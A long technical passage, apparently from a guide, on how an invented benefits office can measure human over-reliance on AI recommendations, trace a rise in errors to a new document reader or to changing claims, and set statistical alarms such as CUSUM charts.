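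Experts who form their own view first seem to give up a right answer less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI system. The researchers counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of genetic test.

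In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a professional who had been right alone went wrong along with the AI. In another 29, the AI's help turned a wrong answer into a right one. The AI also reduced the average error across all estimates. Some of the 38 may be ordinary variation, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks don't always give the same number. No group repeated the task without the AI, so it's unknown how many.

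Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. The share of overturned right answers was the same with and without it (19 of 280), but the mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth instead of 19.4. An office that records only whether a decision was right would miss an effect like this. If its caseworkers set payment amounts as well as granting claims, it should also record how far off the amounts are.

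Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to identify a simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, that advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0% of the time.

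Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience with AI. The cadets also did better in practice rounds and changed their answers less often, whoever the advice came from. But they switched nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the amount of testing made little difference to the public.

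### Why the rates differ

The results range from 4% to 70%, but the percentages measure different things.

| Experiment | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Belzak and colleagues | Fake alerts that proctors accepted | 50%, then 29% |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Easy questions that caseworkers got wrong after a wrong suggestion | 70% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Right answers overturned by the AI, as a share of all assisted estimates | 7% |
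| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (cadets), 9.0% (public) |

The denominators of the last two rates include cases in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this kind of error. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues' model gave rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Rosbach and colleagues don't give the equivalent figure. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in, say, 140 of the 560 estimates, its advice would have overturned a right answer in 27% of those 140, compared with 7% of all 560.

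The rates also depend on how people would have done alone. The caseworkers' 70% error rate includes the 25% who would have got an easy question wrong without a suggestion, so the wrong suggestions added about 45 points. The benefits office therefore needs to give the same files to people who see no recommendation. Suppose those people decide 85% of the files correctly, while reviewers in month 4 catch 55% of the planted errors. Then 15 of the 45 points that reviewers miss come from the difficulty of the files, and the other 30 come from showing a wrong recommendation.

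The timing of the advice probably matters too. The pathologists and cadets gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, while the proctors, teachers and caseworkers saw an answer before forming their own. The lower rates among the pathologists and cadets fit the idea that people defend a view they have already formed, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

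Checking was harder in some experiments than in others. The teachers could count the right answers on a list, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The caseworkers had to know the rules, because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. For a benefits caseworker who can open the invoices with one click, the difficulty of checking is somewhere between these cases.

### Skill and the threshold of evidence

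A catch rate can fall because reviewers have become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or because they now want stronger evidence before they override the software. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two causes.

Suppose every claim gives the caseworker some impression that the recommendation is wrong. The impression is usually stronger for wrong recommendations than for right ones, but the two overlap. The caseworker overrides when the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity measures how far apart the impressions are for wrong and right recommendations, and the criterion measures how high the threshold is:

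sensitivity = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion = −0.5 × (Z(*H*) + Z(*F*))

*H*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override. *F* is the share of right recommendations that they override. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.005) is −2.58. Caseworkers overrode 50 of the 9,500 right recommendations in month 1 and 25 in month 4.

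| | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (*H*) | 80% | 55% |
| Right recommendations overridden (*F*) | 0.53% | 0.26% |
| Sensitivity | 3.40 | 2.92 |
| Criterion | 0.86 | 1.33 |

Both measures got worse. If the caseworkers had only become more reluctant to override, sensitivity would have stayed at 3.40, and with *F* at 0.26% they would have caught about 73% of the errors. Reluctance therefore explains about 7 of the 25 points, and reduced skill in telling right from wrong explains the other 18. Skill here includes what the caseworkers looked at, because even an experienced caseworker can't notice that the income is doubled without opening the invoices.

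To estimate *F*, the office should draw a sample from the overrides, because wrong overrides are so rare that a random sample of 600 claims would contain only one or two. If experts re-decide 100 of the 300 overrides from month 4, they should find about eight that were wrong.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why accuracy alone can miss a change in the threshold. In the study, 290 people in the UK judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

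Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than for people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who had the tools without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those working alone. Participants who knew more about the task did better at it, but their knowledge didn't affect the criterion.

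The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the size of the shift may not carry over to professionals. The result still matters for groups because, if a system recommends "refuse" more often for one group, reviewers who accept that answer on less evidence would wrongly refuse more people in that group, even if total errors stayed the same.

The method also helps to interpret the Duolingo results. Belzak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which proctors rejected more fake alerts after the change but also more genuine ones. If every genuine alert was correct, the proctors' sensitivity rose from 1.34 to 1.68. At their original sensitivity, proctors who went from rejecting 50% of fake alerts to rejecting 71% would also have rejected about 22% of genuine ones, but they rejected only 13%. So the proctors may have become better at judging alerts as well as more willing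 to reject them. The calculation is rough because some of the genuine alerts were probably false alarms.

### From catch rate to final error

Whether a claimant gets the right final decision depends on both the software and the reviewers. In any group, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right recommendations that reviewers override (the same as *F* above).

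A final decision can be wrong in two ways. The recommendation was wrong and the reviewer let it through, which happens in a share *e* × (1 − *c*) of all cases. Or the recommendation was right and the reviewer changed it, which happens in a share (1 − *e*) × *f*. Together:

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the benefits office in month 4, suppose again that someone knows the right answer for every claim.

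| | Self-employed | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 120 (24%) | 380 (4%) | 500 (5%) |
| Of these, caught | 28 (23%) | 247 (65%) | 275 (55%) |
| Right recommendations wrongly overridden | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| Wrong final decisions | 93 | 157 | 250 |
| Final error rate | 18.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

For self-employed people, the formula gives a wrong-decision rate of 0.24 × 0.767 + 0.76 × 0.0026 = 18.6%, compared with only 2.5% overall. They make up 5% of claimants but received 37% of the wrong decisions.

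When the software and the reviewers both get worse, the effects multiply. In month 1, 5% of recommendations for self-employed people were wrong, reviewers caught 80% of those errors, and the wrong-override rate was 0.53%, giving a final error rate of about 1.5%. That rate would have risen to about 5.2% if only the software had got worse, or about 4.1% if only the reviewing had changed. Because both happened, it reached 18.6%.

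The office can estimate *e* for each group from blind re-decisions, *c* from planted errors or the real errors in its sample, and *f* from a sample of overrides. With only 14 errors planted in self-employed claims, the catch rate for that group could be between 8% and 48%, which gives a final error rate of about 13% to 22%. Even 13% is several times the rate for other claimants.

Under the formula, reviewers reduce errors only if they correct more recommendations than they spoil, that is, if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With the office's overall figures for month 4, this holds as long as the software gets more than about 0.5% of claims wrong.

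Where reviewers often reject good advice, the limit is much higher. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time answered only 76% of the questions correctly, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

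## Tracing a fall in performance to a component or data version

By month 4, both the software and the reviewing at the invented benefits office had got worse for self-employed claimants. To repair the software, the office has to find out whether it got worse because of the new document reader, another change the office made around the same time, or a change in the claims people sent in.

### Why timing is weak evidence

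The natural place to start is whatever changed shortly before the errors rose. An invented log for month 3 offers too many suspects.

| Week of the year | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 | Document reader 2.0, with a new prompt |
| 10 | New online form for self-employed people |
| 11 | New screen for caseworkers, with the invoices behind a link |
| 12 | Fourth edition of the caseworker guideline |
| 9 to 13 | More self-employed claimants with income from delivery apps |

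These changes happened at the same time for ordinary reasons. The office rewrote the form to suit the new reader and the guideline to explain the new screen. A local warehouse closed in the same weeks, and some of its workers started delivering food.

The random sample also contains only about seven labelled self-employed claims a week, too few to show whether errors rose in week 10 or week 12. Timing can still rule out releases made after the errors rose.

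Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose mapping which quantities in a system cause which others, then following the map upstream from an alarm. The first step is to find the subsystem where the change started, which could be the data pipeline, the model or the application that uses its predictions. The second is to find the part of that subsystem that introduced the change. If no part did, the next step is to check whether something in the outside world explains it. The paper illustrates the method with an imaginary company and doesn't test it on a real one. Such a search also needs alarms that link to version records, which Nirujan and colleagues found existing tools rarely provide.

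### Three kinds of change in the data

Dolin and colleagues name a third kind of change in the data, label shift, besides concept drift and data drift, which they call covariate shift. In the table, *x* is what the software knows about a claim, *y* is the right answer, and P is how often something occurs.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
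| Covariate shift (inputs) | P(*x*), the mix of claims | P(*y* given *x*), the right answer for a given claim | More people live on delivery work and upload statements from an app |
| Label shift (frequency of outcomes) | P(*y*), the share of claimants who are entitled | P(*x* given *y*), what the claims of entitled people and of others look like | A news report prompts many people who aren't entitled to apply |
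| Concept drift (relation between inputs and outcomes) | P(*y* given *x*) | P(*x*) | After a new law on business expenses, the same invoices entitle more people |

The remedy depends on what changed. After a covariate shift, the office might need to train the scoring model on more claims of the new type. After a label shift, it could often keep the model and recalibrate its scores. After concept drift, it would need new rules and new labels, because the old answers are no longer right.

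Naveed and colleagues note that a shift in outcomes seldom occurs alone. Suppose irregular bank deposits appear in 60% of claims from entitled people and 20% of claims from others. When 70% of all claimants are entitled, 88% of claims with irregular deposits come from entitled people (0.42 / 0.48). If the share of entitled claimants falls to 50%, that figure drops to 75% (0.30 / 0.40). The correct score for these claims has therefore fallen, even though the law is the same and entitled people's claims look the same as before. An analyst who noticed only that the scores had become too high could easily suspect concept drift.

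A fault in the office's own software can also look like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. More of them will leave if people really listen less. But if a database link fails and the system records zero listening for half of the users, those users are no more likely to leave than before.

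The researchers simulated both situations and tried two existing ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the current ones, and it assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each current case with an old one and uses its label, and it assumes that only the way cases are recorded has changed. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score.

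| What really happened | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database link failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true and did worse than assuming no change when it was false. When both kinds of change happened together, neither method helped.

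The benefits office can often tell the two apart by checking a figure that the suspect component doesn't affect. If the average income that the reader extracts for self-employed people has risen but the income they declare on the form hasn't, the reader is the likely cause. If both have risen, better-off people may be applying.

### When a better component makes the system worse

The office's vendor could truthfully say that reader 2.0 reads documents more accurately than the old one. A component can improve on its own test and still harm the system, because later parts have adapted to its old mistakes.

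Suppose that in another office the old reader missed one invoice in five, so the extracted income was typically 20% too low. The real income limit was €1,500 a month, but the scoring model learned a limit of about €1,200 because it was trained on these figures. If a new reader finds every invoice and correctly reports an income of €1,350, the model recommends "refuse" for a person who is entitled.

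Retraining the scoring model on the new reader's output would fix this example, but retraining doesn't always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a later model worse even after retraining. They tested a system that estimates distances from pairs of camera images and uses those distances to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, one car detector's score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 on a 100-point scale, and the matching pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

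The new distance model was more accurate at close range but less accurate farther away, where most cars were. The pedestrian detector had a different problem. Its test counted only people within 20 metres, where the distances had improved, but it had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose data had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2, which was still no better than the original system's 34.4. The upgrade therefore did not improve this detector, though a second type of pedestrian detector did gain from the same change.

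Errors in two components can also cancel each other out, so that repairing one exposes the other. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a similar problem in software that writes captions for images, where improving a component's output didn't guarantee a better caption. The benefits office should therefore judge a new reader by the final recommendations, using real claims and the scoring model currently in use. The order of repairs matters too. If the office retrained the scoring model on month 4's doubled incomes and then fixed the reader, it might create new errors.

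### Claims that were right before the update

An update also changes which cases the system gets wrong. Suppose the office runs all of month 1's claims through the new reader and compares the recommendations with the right answers.

| | Self-employed | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong with the old reader | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Right before, wrong now | 90 | 150 | 240 |
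| Wrong before, right now | 10 | 245 | 255 |
| Wrong with the new reader | 105 | 380 | 485 |

The total number of errors falls by 15, so the update would pass a test on averages. But 240 people who would have received a correct recommendation from the old version now get a wrong one. Researchers call these cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of the cases the old version got right. It is 2.5% for the whole office (240 of 9,500) and 19% for self-employed people (90 of 475).

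Negative flips do extra damage in a system with human review, because caseworkers learn over the years which claims the software handles well and check those less closely. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research on how people who operate a system can do worse after it improves.

It would help if the software could mark the claims that an update is likely to have broken. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that predicts such failures in language models by comparing older and newer versions of openly available models on multiple-choice questions, maths problems and programming tasks. On one programming test, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the usable problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those.

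The new model's confidence was the best predictor of negative flips for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Flips also occurred on questions the old model had been confident about. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) likewise reports that an image model can get cases wrong that its predecessor got right with confidence.

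Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest cases back to the old model, but they tested this only as a proof of concept. Most of their signals require access to a model's internals, which vendors rarely provide. An office with a hosted reader is better off finding negative flips by running the old and new versions on the same labelled claims.

### Replaying the self-employed claims

Replay can separate the effect of the new reader from the effect of different claims, because the office can run stored claims through combinations of versions that never occurred in reality. For the 500 self-employed claims from each month, the procedure is:

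1. Collect the original files, the form and the outside data as they stood on the decision date, along with the experts' labels. Judge each claim by the law in force when the office decided it.
2. Run each month's claims through the versions that processed them at the time. The results should match the recommendations in the decision records. If they don't, something has changed that nobody recorded, and the office should find it before going on.
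3. Swap the reader and leave the scoring model, rules and threshold alone. Run month 1's claims through the new reader and month 4's through the old one.
4. Compare all four sets of recommendations with the labels.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Month 1's claims | Month 4's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Old reader | 5% | 6% |
| New reader | 21% | 24% |

The error rate rose by 19 points, from 5% to 24%. How much of that is due to the reader depends on which change comes first. If the office changes the reader first, errors rise from 5% to 21%, so the reader adds 16 points and the claims add the last 3. If the claims change first, they add 1 point (5% to 6%) and the reader adds 18 (6% to 24%). Neither order is more correct than the other, so the usual solution is to average them:

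reader: (16 + 18) / 2 = 17 points

claims: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points

The two orders give different results because 2 of the 19 points appear only when both changes happen together (24 − 21 − 6 + 5 = 2). The new reader may do especially badly on a kind of document that had become more common by month 4. Averaging the two orders splits these 2 points equally between the changes.

Attributing 17 points of the increase in errors to the new reader is fair, but that figure doesn't predict the effect of going back to the old one. The office would still be processing month 4's claims, so reverting in month 4 would cut the error rate from 24% to 6%, or 18 points. When the two figures are far apart, the predicted effect of reverting should guide any decision to undo an update.

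The new online form may have changed which files people upload, and replay can't remove that influence from month 4's files. The 2 points attributed to "claims" therefore include any effect of the form, the extra delivery workers and anything else that shaped what arrived.

The numbers above are based on labels for all 1,000 claims. With a random sample of 185 from each month, the reader's share would be about 13 to 21 points and the claims' share −3 to 7. The office could be confident that the reader was responsible for most of the fall, but couldn't say whether the claims had become harder. The estimate of the reader's share is more precise because both readers process the same claims, which removes chance differences between samples.

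The office could have done half of this work before the upgrade by running month 1's claims, which already had labels, through the new reader. The result would have been 21%, close to the 24% that followed.

### Several changes at once, and what Shapley values cost

The same averaging works for any number of changes. The result is called a Shapley value, after a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

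share of change *i* = average over all orders of (error rate once *i* has happened − error rate just before it)

The shares always add up to the total rise. If swapping a component makes no difference in any combination, its share is zero.

With *n* changes, the office has to run all 2ⁿ combinations of old and new versions, which is 4 for two changes, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Five changes, 1,000 labelled claims and five runs of each claim come to 160,000 runs. The experts' work doesn't grow with the number of changes, because a claim's label is the same whichever software processes it. For larger numbers of changes, analysts can take a random sample of the orders in which the changes are applied and accept some error.

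The old reader didn't use a language model, so it can't run with the new prompt. The office therefore has to treat reader 2.0 and its prompt as one change, which is usually a minor limitation. It might also be enough to test the two or three changes that affect self-employed claims and leave the rest at their current versions.

### Published methods for attributing a fall to data changes

Replay works well for the office's own software but treats all changes in the claims as a single cause. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide the effect of those changes among separate factors, such as people's ages or the link between age and health. Nobody can rerun the population with only its age changed, so the method estimates the effect by reweighting earlier cases. If the share of over-80s has doubled, each earlier case from that group counts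 twice.

One test of the method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to four in the South. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. The researchers already knew that age contributed, because they had removed many older patients from the training data to create the problem. Adding older patients back to the training data cut the fall in performance by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on all the data or on the few cases from the South.

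The method needs labels from both settings and a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which others. Zhang and colleagues show that the same fall in performance can have different causes under different graphs, and that data alone can't generally reveal which graph is right. Someone has to know, for example, that a person's type of work affects their income and not the other way round. Zhang and colleagues took their hospital graph from earlier work and assumed it was right. *ShapShift* (2026) lists simpler methods that divide a fall only between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. One of these methods then fits a decision tree to find where the relation has changed most.

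The method of Leest and colleagues (2026) comes closest to what the benefits office needs before its labels arrive. It recreates the pipeline fault on old labelled cases, reweights those cases to match the current population, and scores the model on the result. Repeating the test with one fault repaired estimates the gain from that repair. On subscription data with missing values, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. On loan-default data with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

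They also followed the subscription model through twelve weeks in which they introduced five faults, with labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a failed database link affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little, while a wrong payment code mattered more. In week 12, refreshing a badly outdated table would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a data problem is therefore a poor guide to what to repair first. The method missed a sharp fall in week 8 that none of the five faults caused. All the faults were simulated, and for most of the tests the researchers assumed that the monitoring team had already identified them, which is seldom the case in real incidents.

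### Shadow runs and staged releases

An office can avoid much of this tracing by testing its next update in a shadow run, where the new version processes live claims alongside the old one but only the old version's recommendations reach the caseworkers. Both versions process the same claims, so a change in the mix of claims can't explain a difference between their recommendations.

Shadow runs also reduce the number of claims experts must label. When a system only recommends "grant" or "refuse" and the two versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends only on the claims where they disagree. Suppose the old and new readers lead to different recommendations on 110 of month 4's 500 self-employed claims, and experts find the old reader right on 100 of these and the new one right on 10. The new reader causes 90 more errors, which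 raises the error rate by 18 percentage points, and the other 390 claims need no labels for this comparison. The experts shouldn't know which version made which recommendation. The office still needs its random sample to estimate the error rate itself, since both versions may be wrong about the same claims.

A staged release lets the office see how caseworkers react to a new version, which a shadow run can't do because caseworkers never see the new recommendations. The office uses the new version on a random share of claims, compares them with the rest, and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. If the office instead started with one district or the simplest claims, it would be comparing districts or types of claim as well as versions.

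Small groups again make problems hard to detect. A 10% release for one month would include about 50 self-employed claims. If the office labelled all of them and stopped the release at six or more wrong recommendations, it would catch an error rate of 24% about 99% of the time, but a rise to 10% only about 38% of the time. It would also stop a harmless update about 4% of the time. The office could include half of the self-employed claims in the release while keeping the other claims at 10%, but this would put more of the people with the most to lose at risk. A shadow run on that group beforehand is the safer way to get a large enough sample.

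Either way, the office should compare the versions within each cohort, including any failing group it has discovered, such as claims with invoices.

### Vendor models that change or can't be rerun

Replay requires that the office can run every version again. It can rerun its old reader if it kept the software, but it may not be able to rerun reader 2.0, because the vendor can change or withdraw the language model it uses.

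Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often companies change models that they typically offer as fixed versions. For more than four months, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) run by 10 providers. They found likely changes at several providers, including 9 across the 14 endpoints at Fireworks (about 2.2 a year for each endpoint) and 11 across the 71 at Chutes (about 0.8 a year).

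One way to test whether a language model has changed is to send it a single letter, "x", and ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. The test does this ten times, repeats it later, and checks whether the average probabilities have moved further than chance would explain. On 290 deliberately altered copies of small models, it distinguished altered from original slightly better than repeated algebra questions did, though the margins of error overlap. Its clear advantage is price, since an hourly check for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

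The test has two drawbacks for the benefits office. First, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through a large gateway service provide these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies how to detect changes from the answers alone, which any customer can see. Second, a change in how a model completes "x" may come from new hardware and have no effect on invoices. The office would therefore want both the cheap test, to date a change, and the nightly run of 50 test documents, to judge whether the change matters.

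*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a measurement in which the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. The model had not necessarily become worse at programming, since extra formatting around correct code would also stop it from running. Formatting changes can also cause failures in a system with several components. If a component that reads invoices starts to return "€1,150 per month" instead of "1150", it has read the invoice correctly but may still break the next step. The paper argues that customers should treat a hosted model like any other outside software that can change, and test it themselves.

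If the vendor has withdrawn the model behind reader 2.0, the office can't run month 1's claims through it. It can still get the other three figures in the replay table, because the decision records contain what each reader produced at the time and the old reader can process month 4's claims. Those figures are enough to calculate one of the two orders, in which the claims add 1 point and the reader adds 18. The office can't average the two orders, but the 18 points are the figure that matters for a repair.

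If the office has deleted month 1's files and kept only the extracted fields and labels, the same three figures are still available. It could also run the stored fields through a newer scoring model, since that model doesn't use the files. If neither the old files nor the old reader still exists, the best substitute is to recreate the suspected fault on whatever labelled claims are available, as Leest and colleagues do.

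### Answers that vary from run to run

Some of the variation in an unchanged language model's answers is deliberate, because many systems pick each word at random from the likely candidates. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the rest to the computing system, for instance to other customers' requests processed in the same batch. Turning off the deliberate randomness therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers.

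In a replay, this variation can be mistaken for an effect of the version. Suppose the new reader doubles the income on a certain claim in three runs out of five. A single run might or might not show a negative flip. Running each claim five times and recording the share of wrong recommendations gives a steadier figure, here 60%. The office should also run the same version against itself. If two rounds with reader 2.0 give different recommendations for 10 of 500 claims, then 10 differences between the old and new readers would be no cause for concern, but 110 clearly would be.

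### Reviewers can't be replayed

The replay so far explains only the software's recommendations, but claimants receive final decisions, which also depend on caseworkers. The four final error rates calculated earlier for self-employed people can be treated as another replay. The rate was 1.5% in month 1 and 18.6% once both the software and the reviewing had got worse. It would have been 5.2% if only the software had got worse and 4.1% if only the reviewing had. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be introduced attributes 9.1 points of the rise to the software and 8.0 to the reviewing.

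The even split doesn't show that 10.8 of the 17.1 points arise only because the software and the reviewing both got worse. An office that could repair only one of them would therefore still remove most of the harm.

These figures are calculations, though, and they assume that caseworkers would catch the same share of errors whichever reader they worked with. Having the same caseworkers go through the claims again wouldn't test this, because they would remember the claims and have had three more months of exposure to the software than they had in month 1.

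The office can no longer stagger the introduction of the new screen, but it can still test what influences its caseworkers by staggering the reversal. For example, it could put the invoices back on the main screen for 20 of its 40 caseworkers, chosen at random, a month before the other 20, and leave everything else alone.

| Share of self-employed claims where the caseworker opened an income document | Month before | Month after |
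|---|---|---|
| 20 caseworkers with the invoices back on the main screen | 42% | 80% |
| 20 caseworkers still using the link | 42% | 45% |

The first group rose by 38 points. The second rose by 3, perhaps because of a quieter month, so the new screen layout accounts for about 35. With 250 self-employed claims per group each month, the margin of error is at least 12 points either way, and more if caseworkers differ a lot in their habits. When the second group gets the new layout a month later, its figure should jump too. If it doesn't, something else probably caused the difference between the groups.

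Caseworkers may open a document without catching the error in it, so the office should also plant errors in both groups' cases. Sixty a month would give 30 per group, enough to notice a very large difference in the catch rate but not a moderate one. A staggered change also fails if the groups influence each other, for instance if caseworkers with the old screen hear from colleagues that the invoices are worth checking. Using whole teams that sit apart reduces this influence but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

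## Setting alarms and acting on them

The invented benefits office could trace the errors on self-employed claims to its new document reader by the end of month 6, about four months after the reader went into use. An alarm might have cut that to a few weeks. An alarm is a rule, written in advance, for when a change in the figures is large enough to act on. Staff learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too easily, but one that is too strict misses failures in small groups.

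### Twenty cohorts and twelve false alarms a year

Suppose the office tests 20 cohorts every month for a change in their error rates, each at the usual 5% level. Even if nothing changes, it can expect 12 false alarms from its 240 tests a year. If the tests are independent, 64% of months will have at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). With one real failure a year, staff would investigate about 12 false alarms for every real one.

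The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests and gives each cohort a significance level of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month at 5% or less, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% four times out of five, the office would need about 330 labelled claims from the cohort instead of 185.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this with p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. The office sorts the cohorts from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each a limit. With 20 cohorts and an accepted false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is the cohort's rank × 10% / 20. The office then finds the last cohort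 in the list whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that cohort and all those before it.

| Cohort | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 0.0001 | 0.005 | yes |
| Paper forms | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| Foreign-language forms | 0.007 | 0.015 | yes |
| Aged 60 and over | 0.030 | 0.020 | no |
| Northern district | 0.045 | 0.025 | no |
| The other 15 | above 0.10 | 0.030 to 0.100 | no |

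An uncorrected 5% test would have flagged five cohorts, and the Bonferroni correction would have flagged only one. If no cohort had changed, the procedure would still raise an alarm in up to 10% of months, or up to about one month a year.

Cohorts overlap. A self-employed person over 60 who applies on paper, for example, is in three of them. The procedure can handle the usual kind of overlap, where error rates in related groups rise together. Dolin and colleagues mention two newer methods for offices that run many monitors at once. e-BH works with any kind of overlap. SAFFRON suits tests that arrive one after another, because it sets each test's significance level from an error budget that grows when a test raises an alarm.

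### Looking at the same data repeatedly

A different problem arises if the office adds newly labelled claims to one growing sample and retests the whole sample every week, because each test can raise a false alarm. At a 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. If the office kept testing for long enough, a false alarm would be certain.

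The office could wait and test once, but the delay would harm claimants. It could instead use a test that stays valid however often anyone checks the results. Suppose the normal error rate is 5% and the office wants to detect a rise to 10%. It starts with a score of 1. For each wrong recommendation, it multiplies the score by 2, because errors are twice as likely at 10% as at 5%. For each correct one, it multiplies the score by 0.947 (0.90 / 0.95).

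If the true error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the office can check it after every claim and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

This test is slower to detect a rise in errors after a long good period, because the score falls while the error rate is normal. After 1,000 claims at the normal error rate, the score would typically be around 0.00000006. If the error rate then jumped to 24%, the score would take about 157 more claims to reach 20, compared with 24 if it had started from 1.

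### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by never letting the score fall below its starting point. It uses the logarithms of the same multipliers, so the office adds instead of multiplying. Each error adds 0.693 and each right recommendation subtracts 0.054:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 0.693 for an error, or − 0.054 for a right recommendation)

The total starts at 0, and the office raises an alarm when it reaches 4. Each error adds 0.693 and each correct recommendation subtracts 0.054, so it takes 13 correct recommendations to cancel one error. At a 5% error rate, errors are 20 claims apart on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 24%, they are about four claims apart, and the total climbs by an average of 0.24 × 0.693 − 0.76 × 0.054 = 0.125 per claim. It therefore takes roughly 4 / 0.125 = 32 claims to reach 4.

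| True error rate | Average change per claim | Labelled claims until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.017 | a false alarm every 3,000 to 4,000 |
| 10% | +0.021 | roughly 194 |
| 15% | +0.058 | roughly 69 |
| 24% | +0.125 | roughly 32 |

The last three figures come from simple division. Real waits vary a lot, and at 10% they tend to be somewhat shorter than 194 because the total can't fall below zero.

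How long the chart takes to raise an alarm depends on how quickly experts label claims. If they re-decide 185 self-employed claims a month, the chart would detect month 4's failure after about five days' worth of claims, and a rise to 10% after about a month. With only the 30 self-employed claims in the uniform sample, the same alarms would take about one month and six months. The last time the chart's total was at zero gives a rough starting date for the problem, which the office can compare with its log of changes.

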